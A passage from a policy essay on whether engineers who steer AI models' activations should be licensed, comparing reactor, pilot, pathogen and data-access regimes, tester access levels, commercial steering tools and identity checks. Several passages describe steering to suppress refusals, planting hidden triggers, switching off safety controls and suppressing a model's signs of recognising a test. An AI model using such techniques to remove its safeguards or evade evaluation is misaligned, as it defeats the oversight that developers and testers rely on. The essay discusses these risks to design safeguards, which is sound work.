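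States can still let dentists run dental boards after the ruling. It concerns state boards, so it would probably offer little protection against a federal board like the one Sharma proposes. Steering invites the same sort of dispute over which work needs a licence. If the law defined steering broadly enough to include prompt writing, a board of steering engineers could write to a small firm that sells prompts for friendlier chatbots and tell it to get a licence. The firm would probably give up before a court decided whether the board was right.

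### The public-interest account

Self-interest explains only part of this history. Carollo and colleagues also scored occupations by how serious a mistake could be, how complex the work was and how much contact workers had with the public. An occupation one standard deviation above average on any of these measures was 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to be regulated in 2020. The riskier and more complex occupations also tended to have laws passed earlier.

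States seem to have chosen sensibly among the options. They have tended to license work that is both risky and complex, certify work that is complex but not risky, and register work that is risky but not complex. Steering a public chatbot to refuse fewer requests looks more like the work that states license. Making a shopping assistant more concise is complex but poses little risk, so states following the same pattern would at most certify it.

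Over time, though, licensing spread to jobs where the safety argument for it is weaker. Every state licenses barbers, whose work scores below average for both risk and complexity. Economists call the usual alliance behind such laws "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers who wanted to restrict alcohol on moral grounds and the smugglers who profited when it was illegal. A campaign for a steering licence could easily include both people who fear hidden manipulation and companies that want fewer rivals, though the companies' motives wouldn't make the fear less reasonable.

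The politics of licensing have also changed. Since 1980, the party in power has been a better predictor of new licensing laws than the size of the occupation, and the federal government has effectively required some of these laws. No professional association for people who steer models seems to exist yet, so politicians might well propose a licence before any such group does. The companies would still have plenty of influence over the details.

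### Who would control a steering licence?

No study covers a licence for steering, so any answer has to extrapolate from other occupations. Most people who know how to steer the largest models work for the few companies that build them. A licensing authority would need their help to write an exam, and they would naturally test what their employers do. A sensible question about one company's internal tools might be impossible for outsiders to answer.

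Companies and their engineers would sometimes want different things from licensing. Licensing individuals would make qualified engineers scarcer and raise their pay, at the companies' expense. Licensing organisations would protect large companies from competition, because smaller firms would struggle with the cost of records, audits and lawyers. Large developers might therefore oppose an exam for engineers but support audits of organisations. Both groups would benefit from a grandfather clause exempting those already doing the work, but it would also exempt the insiders whose access makes secret steering easiest.

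Students elsewhere would be at a disadvantage if the only approved courses were at a few universities or companies with access to large models. Independent researchers would be exempt while they worked on their own machines, but would count as operators if they publicly demonstrated a steered model. Researchers at UC San Diego and Brunel University of London produced some of the evidence on what steering can do. If a licence discouraged such work, the authority would have less evidence on which to base its exam.

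Small firms would face the fixed costs described above. A tutoring company could buy a ready-made service from a licensed host, which might be safer but would leave it with fewer hosts to choose from. People in other countries might have to qualify again for each market. That could also harm users. Yang and colleagues found that steering did more damage outside English, and an engineer in Seoul is more likely than one in San Francisco to notice errors in a chatbot's Korean.

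### Safeguards from other fields

Some professions limit how many of their own members sit on the bodies that oversee them. In England and Wales, most members of the board that oversees the regulators of lawyers must be non-lawyers, and half of the General Medical Council's governing members are not doctors. Lay members can ask why a rule is necessary, but they would depend on experts for the answer on a subject as technical as steering. Some of those experts could come from universities or from government teams such as the one behind vLLM-lens, rather than from the regulated companies.

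Exemptions can protect people who are learning or doing research. Medical students treat patients under supervision before they have a licence, and American engineering graduates can work under a licensed engineer. A steering law could exempt research, as Sharma's proposal does, and also small public demonstrations. It might limit the number of users so that a company couldn't avoid needing a licence by calling a commercial product research.

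The exam could be open to anyone, whatever their degree, employer or nationality. The authority could publish past papers and pass rates, and give current staff a year or two to pass instead of exempting them permanently. Insiders would then have less to gain from strict rules, though large companies would still find it easier to pay for exam preparation.

An expiry date on a licensing law forces lawmakers to reconsider a requirement they would otherwise leave alone. Plemmons and Timmons, in *Occupational Licensing*, describe such laws in Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio, along with reviews by state governors. States have abolished few licences, and only some of those through an ordinary vote to repeal, which suggests that expiry dates can work. Most people who testify at a review will hold the licence, so the reviewers would also need to hear from those who failed the exam or never applied. For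 steering, a three-year expiry date would probably be better than the longer intervals that suit dentistry, because the techniques in the first exam may be out of use by then.

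## How are the operators of hazardous equipment and sensitive data licensed?

Most research on licensing concerns ordinary services such as teaching, accounting and driving. Steering a widely used model is more like jobs in which a few people control something that could harm many others. Reactor operators, airline pilots, scientists who handle dangerous pathogens and researchers who use confidential records all need official permission, but governments check different things for each. Reactor operators have to demonstrate skill, while for scientists who want to work with anthrax, the American government mainly checks official records and leaves the training to the laboratory.

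### Reactor operators

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who operates the controls of a commercial power reactor or supervises those who do. Applicants need several years of related experience, according to an NRC background note, and the plant that plans to employ them must train them and certify that they are ready. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, they then answer 75 multiple-choice questions, of which they must get at least 80% right, and take a practical test that includes a walk through the plant and a demonstration on its simulator. Senior operators, who supervise, answer 25 more questions and take a harder practical test.

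The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes a class of 20 workers who prepared full time for nearly two years for the NRC's licensing exams. Only ten reached the exams. One failed both tests, and six passed the practical but failed the written one, so at most three passed both.

That class did unusually badly. In the 2016 fiscal year the NRC examined 502 applicants, and about 95% of would-be operators and 94% of would-be senior operators passed. These rates leave out anyone who gave up during training. The plants also prepared about 93% of the exams, for the NRC to approve. This makes sense because plant staff know their control rooms well, but it gives employers the kind of influence that large AI developers would probably have over an exam in steering.

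A reactor operator's licence is valid only at the facility named in the application. It lasts six years but ends early if the operator leaves the company, whereas Sharma wanted AI engineers to keep their licences if they moved to a rival. Operators also have a medical examination every two years, take drug tests and keep passing their employer's exams. The NRC's *§ 55.61 Modification and revocation of licenses* lists the grounds for revoking a licence, which include false statements, breaches of the rules and any conduct that the NRC considers a hazard to safe operation. The last ground is broad enough to cover an insider who has found a gap in the rules.

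All operators of American power reactors are licensed, so no one can compare them with unlicensed ones. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows that good exam results don't guarantee that operators will respond correctly in an emergency. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the operators, all of them licensed, misread the signs and cut back the emergency supply. The presidential commission investigating the accident found that candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in the NRC's tests, but that their training had not prepared them for what happened.

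Licensing by facility would suit steering in one respect, because side effects differ from model to model. But a reactor can run for 60 years or more, while a leading AI model is often out of date within a year. Anyone who spent two years qualifying to steer a particular model might well find that its developer had withdrawn it.

Rules the NRC issued in March 2026 remove the need for individually licensed operators at some new reactor designs, those that can meet the safety criteria in an accident without anyone having to act. The law firm Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that "generally licensed" operators replace them. The NRC's *Part 53* specifies that generally licensed operators need not apply to the NRC. An AI company could similarly build software that caps the strength of steering and blocks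 a vector until the steered model has passed a set of tests. That would prevent many mistakes, but whoever controlled the software could still switch the limits off.

### Airline pilots and the 1,500-hour rule

An American airline pilot needs a licence, called a certificate, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Candidates take a written test, a flight test and a medical examination, and need a further qualification for each type of large aircraft. The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate, and can do so immediately in an emergency. The pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates accidents.

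The main dispute is over how much experience to require. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's "inappropriate response" to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. In 2010 Congress passed a law that, from 2013, required first officers (co-pilots) to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. Captains already needed that many, but first officers had needed only about 250. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, military pilots can qualify with 750 hours and people with aviation degrees with 1,000 or 1,250. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) puts the cost of qualifying at $80,000 to $100,000 or more.

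The first officer on the Colgan flight had 2,244 flight hours on the night of the crash, so she met the new 1,500-hour standard. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that she had fewer than 1,500 when the airline hired her, so the rule would only have delayed her hiring.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, believes the rule has saved many lives. ALPA (2026) reports that American airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the rule, and that the fatality rate was 99.8% lower between 2010 and 2024. That period excludes the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people.

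In a statement quoted in Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training*, the union said there had been no fatal passenger airline accidents since Congress passed the law in 2010. The first three of those years came before the rule took effect, which weakens the union's argument. Airlines may have started hiring more experienced pilots in anticipation, but the same law also ordered new limits on pilots' working hours and more training in recovering from stalls, and either could have helped. The union's members gain when pilots are scarce, and the airlines that oppose the rule would gain from a larger supply.

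There is little direct evidence on whether flying hours affect safety. According to Reason, the FAA found in 2013 no quantifiable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. Researchers who had observers watch airline crews at work for six weeks wrote that there was "little or no scientific evidence" behind the industry's thresholds, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Of the first officers in 50 major American airline accidents from 1991 to 2010, 96% had at least 2,000 hours, but this proves little without knowing how many safe flights had inexperienced first officers.

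The Air Current, an aviation news service, doubts that anyone will establish a link, because pilots' experience varies so much. It suggests that the rule may have helped indirectly by empowering pilots to push back, presumably against their employers. Sharma hopes a licence would do the same for AI engineers. Counting hours would be a poor way to achieve that in steering, because an engineer could log 1,500 hours by leaving a script running for two months without looking at the results.

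### Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. It registers organisations and approves individuals separately. An organisation must describe its work, its rooms and the people who will have access, and then pass an inspection. The FBI checks individuals' records for legal bars such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or being in the country unlawfully. This check is valid for three years and does not test scientific skill.

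According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. The records check excluded 18 people that year, about one for every 234 approvals. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded. Inspectors made 196 visits. The programme can suspend or revoke an organisation's registration. It did neither in 2024, but it referred one organisation for a possible fine. Joining can be slow, and one organisation that applied in 2019 was still waiting at the start of 2024. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

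The safety record looks good. Nobody reported a theft in 2024. Of the nine reported losses, eight resulted from poor record-keeping, and in the other the organisation recovered the missing material. Organisations also reported 273 "releases", most of which exposed staff to an agent through accidents such as spills or needle injuries, but no one fell ill.

Afterwards 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and 876 of them worked at organisations outside the programme. These include hospital laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Most of the people exposed may therefore not have known they were handling something for which others need a licence. A company that moves a slider marked "friendlier" could likewise steer a model's internals without knowing it.

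A records check does little to stop insiders with clean records. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who studied anthrax at an army laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a panel of scientists later judged that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender was fully qualified to work with anthrax. Of the 230 organisations, the 119 that hold the most dangerous agents must now assess their staff's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards.

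### Researchers who use confidential data

The UK's scheme for confidential data is probably the closest of the four to steering, because it protects computer files, which are easy to copy. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, researchers can study detailed government records with the names removed. Removing names does not always prevent people from being identified, since a table of incomes by village and occupation could reveal what the only dentist in a village earns.

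The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researcher, the project and the organisation that provides the secure computer system. Researchers need a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years' experience of quantitative research. They also take a short course on handling data safely and pass a test. Accreditation lasts five years. The project has to serve the public good, the data stay on the secure system, and staff check each table before the researcher can take it away. The Authority can withdraw accreditation from someone who breaks the rules, and unlawfully disclosing personal information can lead to two years in prison.

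Statisticians call this approach the "Five Safes", meaning safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The Office for National Statistics developed it in the early 2000s. Strong controls in one area can make up for weak ones in another. For example, anybody may read a published table because staff have made sure that it identifies no one.

An authority regulating steering could ask who wants to steer a model, for what purpose, on whose servers, with access to which layers, and how the steered model behaves before it reaches users. A personal licence covers only the first question. Checking outputs would do more than a licence to help a tutoring company whose chatbot gets sums wrong, and a secure setting that records every change would do more to deter a dishonest engineer. There seems to be no published comparison of leaks by accredited and unaccredited researchers, so the case for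 the accreditation scheme rests mostly on its design.

### Would these controls work on a steering vector?

Besides licensing the person, each of the four regimes controls a place or a piece of equipment and has some way of finding out when things go wrong.

| Regime | Other permission needed | What inspectors can count | How problems come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Licence for the plant | Reactors and fuel | Alarms, reports from the plant, inspections |
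| Airlines | Certificates for the airline and the aircraft | Aircraft | Crashes, flight recorders, pilots' reports |
| Pathogens | Registration of the organisation, approval of each transfer | Vials, imperfectly | Compulsory reports, illness |
| Confidential data | Accreditation of the project and the system | Accounts on the system | Checks on outputs, computer logs |
| Steering | None specific to steering | Servers and accounts, but not vectors | Users' complaints, if at all |

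Site licensing would suit steering fairly well when a company keeps a model on its own servers. An authority could license the company and require it to approve each employee who can access the model's activations, much as a power company vouches for its plant operators. But people who run open-weight models on their own machines have no site to license.

Steering vectors are much harder to count than hazardous equipment, because a 16-kilobyte vector fits in an email and someone who has deleted it can soon compute it again. Pathogens pose a milder version of this problem. Bacteria multiply, so a thief can take a few cells from a vial and leave the inventory looking complete. The pathogen programme can still approve transfers individually, and it approved 231 in 2024. A host that steers each customer's requests differently might apply more vectors than that in a minute.

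A steering vector has no effect until someone adds it to a model's activations, and the largest models need expensive chips to run. Inspectors could therefore count the servers that run those models and the accounts that can steer them. The UK protects sensitive data in roughly the same way, since a copy of a researcher's program is harmless without access to the records.

Steering incidents would also be harder to investigate than air crashes. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and the NTSB can spend a year working out what happened. A slightly slanted answer from a steered model leaves no such evidence unless the host has kept a log. The storage needed is too small to justify not keeping one. A million different steering vectors of 16 kilobytes each would take up about 16 gigabytes, as much as the weights of one small model, and the layer, strength, time and engineer's name would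 add very little. A dishonest host could alter its own log, so it would have to send a digital fingerprint of each entry to an outsider when the entry is made. A licensing authority would also learn from the logs which mistakes are common, which it would need to know to write a useful exam.

### What does a written exam still prove?

A language model can now come close to passing one part of the reactor operators' exam. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on 14 past papers about basic reactor physics and engineering. Each paper had 50 four-option questions and a pass mark of 80%. The unaltered model got 52% of the answers right and passed none. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions, with explanations written by a stronger model, and gave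 it extracts from official handbooks to consult. It got 79.8% right and passed 8 of the 14.

Hwang and colleagues tested the model on exam papers from a fundamentals test that the NRC discontinued in March 2022. The test had no practical part and no questions about a particular plant or its emergency procedures. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the model passed the NRC's licensing exam. They chose a model that could run on one workstation because nuclear plants often can't send data to outside companies. The strongest commercial models would probably have scored higher.

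Oddly, the model's score rose only on questions without pictures, from 47% to 83%. On the 136 questions with a diagram or other figure, it went from 71% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. An examiner might worry about a trainee whose reading of plant diagrams had not improved, but could not tell this from the total.

Luck also matters near the pass mark. A candidate with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, compared with about 8% for a candidate with a 70% chance and 99% for one with a 90% chance. The exam therefore separates weak candidates from strong ones quite well, but the result is close to a coin toss for borderline candidates, including this model.

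It is more troubling that the NRC took 40 of each exam paper's 50 questions directly from a public question bank, because 40 is exactly the pass mark. A person who had memorised the answers to the roughly 2,140 questions for one type of reactor could have passed without understanding any of them. The model could not do this, because the researchers had removed matching questions from its training material. Some close variants remained, but leaving those out of the marking hardly changed its score.

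Passing a written licensing exam means more for a person than for a language model, because people who have one skill tend to have related ones. Someone who can explain why a pump is failing has usually spent months around pumps, and will probably also recognise the sound of a failing one. An examiner can therefore reasonably infer some practical skill from a written paper that doesn't test it. The inference doesn't work for a language model, or for a person secretly using one. An unsupervised online exam in steering would now prove little except that the candidate had access to a good model.

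A supervised exam still shows what candidates know without help, which matters a great deal for a reactor operator responding to an alarm. It matters less for an engineer choosing a value of α, who has time to look things up and probably has an AI assistant. The engineer more often needs to notice that the assistant's advice is wrong or the steered model has developed a fault.

A practical test would be a better measure of that. The two kinds of test seem to measure different things, since the six reactor candidates passed the practical one but failed the written one. Examiners could give each candidate a steered model with a planted fault, such as a tutoring chatbot that makes mistakes with fractions, and ask them to find the fault within an hour. Reactor simulators are expensive and only imitate a control room, but a copy of a language model works as well as the original, so the test could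 be cheap and realistic.

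## How do developers grant access to model internals now?

The company that holds a commercial model's weights decides who else may access them, and engineers don't currently have to pass a licensing exam to steer the model. Access usually depends on a contract that the company wrote and can change. These contracts already cover some of what a licence would, such as who may change a model and when they lose permission. The most detailed proposals for granting access concern outside safety testers, who need deeper access than most customers do.

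### Structured access and what researchers asked for

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described "structured access", a middle course between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model entirely private. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes Shevlane's definition, "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to stop the user from doing harm, whether on purpose or by accident, and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. In practice the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API).

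Steering doesn't fit this definition well, because it modifies the model. A developer could still let customers send steering vectors to a server that limits and logs what they do, without giving them access to the weights.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access safety research requires. They sorted the types of access into five groups: sampling (collecting a model's answers automatically), fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and background information such as what the training data contained. Modifying the internals includes changing activations in place, as steering does. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its answers, often need to do this. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get enough access to the most capable models.

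Even so, Bucknall and Trager left steering out of the core features they recommended for a research API. They asked for word probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about how companies build their models. At the time, most tests of a model's abilities needed only its answers. The interviewees thought tests based on a model's internals would be valuable, but disagreed about how attainable such tests were.

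Companies have met these requests unevenly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune models, adjust sampling and see word probabilities. More recently, some testers have read the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers details of their safety filters. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester with full access to the internals of a closed model. They relied on public information, so a company may have granted such access privately.

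### Three levels of access for testers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues created a taxonomy of access to give companies, testers and officials a common vocabulary. It divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have.

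Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. They may also get a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission to turn off the filters around the model. Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's workings, such as the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, testers can view and change the model's activations and see its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect its score on a chosen measure.

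The information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. A company can disclose a little or a lot about each. For test results, the minimum might be a bare assurance. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

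The time testers get varies just as much. The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Testers with so little time can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat a test that failed. But if testers have a long window, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one they tested.

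Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels.

| Level | What testers can do | What they learn | Business days | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read the reasoning, use versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, outline of training data, safety measures | At least 20 | No |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune on their own data, change sampling, see word probabilities | Also test methods and settings for connected tools | At least 20 | No |
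| AL3 (white-box) | Also view and change activations, fine-tune towards any goal they define | Also detailed training data, full test reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 | Yes |

They think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a model with significantly greater abilities. AL3 might suit a still larger advance, especially if the decision to release depends on the tests. They match the levels to the European code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

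Only AL3 permits steering, but AL2 testers may be able to change a model's behaviour just as much. Unfiltered fine-tuning can remove refusals or make a model more formal, and a steering vector stored as a bias is itself a small change to the weights. The order of the levels partly reflects what access companies have already been willing to grant and how much of their technology an outsider could work out. A licensing authority would care more about the effect on users. It might have no reason to license these testers, because someone who steers a test copy that nobody else uses is not an operator.

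### What deeper access gains and risks

The main benefit of deeper access is that testers miss fewer dangers. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who see only answers need n attempts to have a 95% chance of catching it, where

1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95

which gives n ≈ 3,000. Testers who can see word probabilities could read the figure of 0.001 after one attempt. Real dangers seldom come down to one word, but the same information makes many measurements more precise. Testers with more time and context are also less likely to raise false alarms.

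White-box access allows tests that prompting cannot. Outsiders would need AL3 to repeat Anthropic's experiments in suppressing a model's signs of recognising a test, so for now the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of them. AL3 would also let testers see the company's rules on which employees can access the model, which affect the risk of insider abuse.

Deeper access could also expose a company's secrets. Researchers have worked out the width of a commercial model's activations from its word probabilities, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct more of the model. A dishonest tester could use an unrestricted version of the model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one might leak a list of weaknesses or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Supervising testers also takes staff time.

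Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use. Testers can work through an API so that the weights never leave the company, or visit the company's offices under escort. Their accounts can expire automatically and reach only what the test requires. A log can record everything they do, and a confidentiality agreement gives the company grounds to sue over leaks. More elaborate privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

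The paper concludes that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and treats AL3 as experimental. It also suggests that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for white-box access, because a company that lets testers send prompts for a week may still refuse to let them change the model's activations.

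### The access and risk matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) examines the security risks in more detail. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The paper covers outside testers of closed models, not hosts or a developer's own staff.

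The paper's matrix has a row for each kind of access, such as sending prompts or reading the training data, and a column for each risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. The row for changing a model's internals includes steering.

| Risk | Rating | What could happen |
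|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Someone copies the weights with the safety training removed |
| Reconstruction of the company's methods | None given | |
| Manipulation | High | Someone plants a hidden trigger for bad behaviour or removes a safety control |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Fine-tuning or an edit switches off refusals |
| Use as a weapon | High | Someone sets off the hidden trigger to cause harm |
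| Accidental exposure | Medium | An experiment produces behaviour that nobody intended |
| Stolen login details | Medium | A thief uses the account to gain wider control |
| Access that lasts too long | High | Unauthorised changes continue after the permitted period |

No other row has more than two high ratings, and Hurel and colleagues judge this to be the riskiest kind of access overall.

Suppose a testing firm has permission to steer a new model for four weeks. One of its engineers could suppress the model's refusals and ask for help with a cyberattack, so the developer should run the tests in a sealed environment and review the session logs. If the engineer's account still works in the fifth week, a thief with the password could do the same. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys and a checklist for ending access. They also want developers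 to vet testers and assess the firm's security before granting access. These controls, like the American programme for dangerous pathogens, mostly address trustworthiness and security, and none of them tests technical skill.

The ratings are less informative about steering than they look, because the same row also covers edits to the weights and to safety controls. Hurel and colleagues define manipulation as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model, whereas the effect of a trick prompt ends with the session. Steering can resemble either. A steering vector that a tester applies to a private copy disappears when the test ends, but one that a host applies might affect every customer for months. A matrix for operators would need separate rows for these cases. The ratings also rest largely on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect to revise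 them.

### Steering tools on sale

Goodfire no longer sells the steering interface that it promoted in 2024 as part of a service called Ember. The interface gave users structured access to steering, through controls that Goodfire had chosen in advance. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* describes how the company removed controls linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply by email for the removed controls, and Goodfire decided case by case.

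Goodfire's current product is Silico, a platform on which an AI agent runs experiments on a customer's model. The *Silico Terms of Use* list "steer" among the platform's purposes, along with testing, monitoring and improving models. Companies can request early access on the product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico costs $1,000 a month, which buys enough computing for five to ten automated experiments a week, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Goodfire also offers grants to AI safety researchers.

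Silico customers can upload or connect their own models. They already have access to those models' internals, so if Goodfire closed a customer's account, the customer would lose a convenient tool but could still steer the model.

Goodfire's contract makes customers responsible for everything their staff and contractors do on the platform. Goodfire may suspend an account if it reasonably decides that the customer has broken the agreement or poses a security, legal or operational risk. The clauses on access and suspension include no test of competence and no appeal. Goodfire gives no warranty that the results will be accurate, and limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A tutoring company that paid $1,000 a month and ended up with a chatbot that got sums wrong could recover at most $12,000, and its pupils are not parties to the contract.

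Balsam says Goodfire adds its own safeguards, including a language model that reviews what users do and automated monitoring of activations. The rules depend on the model's size. Goodfire doesn't mind if a customer removes the refusals from a model with 8 billion weights, but it would not allow this on a highly capable one with trillions. A licence could sensibly make the same distinction. Balsam admits that it is hard to know when to intervene without obstructing legitimate research, and won't describe all the safeguards because that would make them easier to evade. This secrecy is reasonable for a company, but a public authority would find it harder to defend.

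Balsam is also lukewarm about steering as a product, calling it "cheating as a solution" because it shows what a mechanism does without repairing the model. One problem with Ember was that steering was useful only within a narrow range of strengths. Balsam explains that pushing activations in a straight line often moves them outside the region the model normally uses. If the days of the week form a circle, a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts through the middle, where there is no day. Goodfire now gets better results by following the curve, but this would be harder to offer as a simple slider.

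Some steering is free. Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains that visitors to its website can choose a model, pick a trait and move a slider, but must sign in to add their own vector. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service developed at Northeastern University, runs researchers' experiments on large open-weight models. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as a shared resource for scientists, and the service's software gives them access to activations, gradients and weights. According to Ramp Labs, the finance company Ramp has built a demonstration in which a model turns every question, even one about the weather, into a discussion of expense claims.

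None of these services appears to let outsiders steer the leading closed models. Silico's research agent runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't give customers access to those models' activations. If outside safety testers had no white-box access in January, ordinary customers probably had none either.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Developers have done more to control who may use their models' most dangerous abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hurel and colleagues describe as a vetting system for cybersecurity researchers. Researchers who pass can use more permissive models for defensive work, such as finding flaws before criminals do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives selected organisations a model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

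These programmes control access to a model's capabilities, not its internals. A security firm with trusted access still sends prompts and reads answers, which is what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. The firm gets a model that refuses less often, but OpenAI or Anthropic made that change and can reverse it. For many customers this may be better than steering. They get the behaviour they want, and the developer can test one approved version instead of thousands of customers' steering vectors.

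The companies decide who gets access. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's scheme as based on identity and trust. Neither their paper nor a later RUSI commentary describes an appeal process for rejected applicants, though the programmes may have one. Balsam regards both companies' schemes as very exclusive, perhaps for good reason, and notes that many start-ups are outside them. Some of those start-ups defend themselves with open-weight models instead.

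### The case against company-run tiers

RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026) accepts that there are good reasons to give different users different access, as developers have done since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It objects to the lack of accountability. Companies set the tiers themselves, and people given less access may not know the criteria or be able to challenge the decision. It criticises governments for the same reason. An American executive order in June 2026 provided for voluntary government previews of certain new models before other trusted partners see them, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified. The EU can also demand access to models, but its powers to do so are set out publicly in the AI Act.

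One of the three harmful consequences RUSI expects is fragmentation, because each company and government uses its own terms. Some security researchers don't understand what kind of access a developer has given them. If hosts sold steering in the same way, one might approve a vector that another had rejected, and a customer could shop around for the most lenient host.

Another problem is exclusion, mainly of people outside the United States. A US export directive in June led Anthropic to cut off its two newest models for every customer, and allied countries saw how quickly they could lose a service they relied on. RUSI argues that such episodes push governments towards building their own models or adopting Chinese open-weight ones. That would move steering from servers where a company can log each change to machines where nobody can.

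RUSI's last concern is capture, meaning that governments may shape what the companies offer, not that a profession may take over its regulator. Each developer negotiates alone, and one that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse a demand. Being a trusted partner is also commercially valuable. RUSI thinks a published standard would make pressure easier to resist, because a company could point to rules that also applied to its rivals. A government could plausibly press a host to steer its chatbot's political answers, and a private contract would offer the public little protection.

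Defenders of company-run tiers can reply that companies change their terms much faster than legislators can amend a statute. Anthropic replaced its hidden limits on requests about building frontier models two days after launching Fable 5. RUSI concedes that standards bodies often move slowly.

A company can loosen its terms as quickly as it tightens them, and it answers mainly to its customers and investors. Goodfire's customers lost Ember when Goodfire retired it. Anthropic acted only after criticism, and outsiders can't criticise steering that a company keeps secret.

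Speed matters most for technical details, such as the maximum strength of a vector or the tests it must pass, which need to change much more often than applicants' rights. A law could require companies to publish their criteria, decide promptly and hear appeals, but let them set the technical limits. RUSI proposes something similar for access in general, with basic disclosure rules and a shared vocabulary now and formal standards later.

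## What can identity checks achieve?

Whoever sets the rules for access to a model, someone has to check the identity of the people requesting it. Banks do this under anti-money-laundering laws, and AI companies have begun to do something similar. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks are much quicker than getting a licence. A Claude user with a passport and a phone can typically finish in under five minutes.

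### The parts of KYC

KYC has four parts. The table shows how each applies to a company that hosts a model and sells steering to businesses, with the tutoring company as its customer.

| Part | What the host does | What it learns about the tutoring company |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Checks registration papers and the director's passport | The company exists and the director is real |
| Risk assessment | Looks at the customer's country, owners, business and plans | Teaching children arithmetic looks harmless |
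| Monitoring | Watches for use that doesn't fit those plans | The requests are all about fractions |
| Reporting | Tells an authority about suspicious customers | There is nothing to report |

The tutoring company passes every check, but its friendlier chatbot still gets sums wrong. None of the four parts tests competence. A maths test would catch the fault, but it would check the model rather than the customer.

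KYC also adds little protection against a dishonest engineer at the host, whose employer has presumably already checked their identity. KYC is aimed at outsiders who want to hide who they are.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

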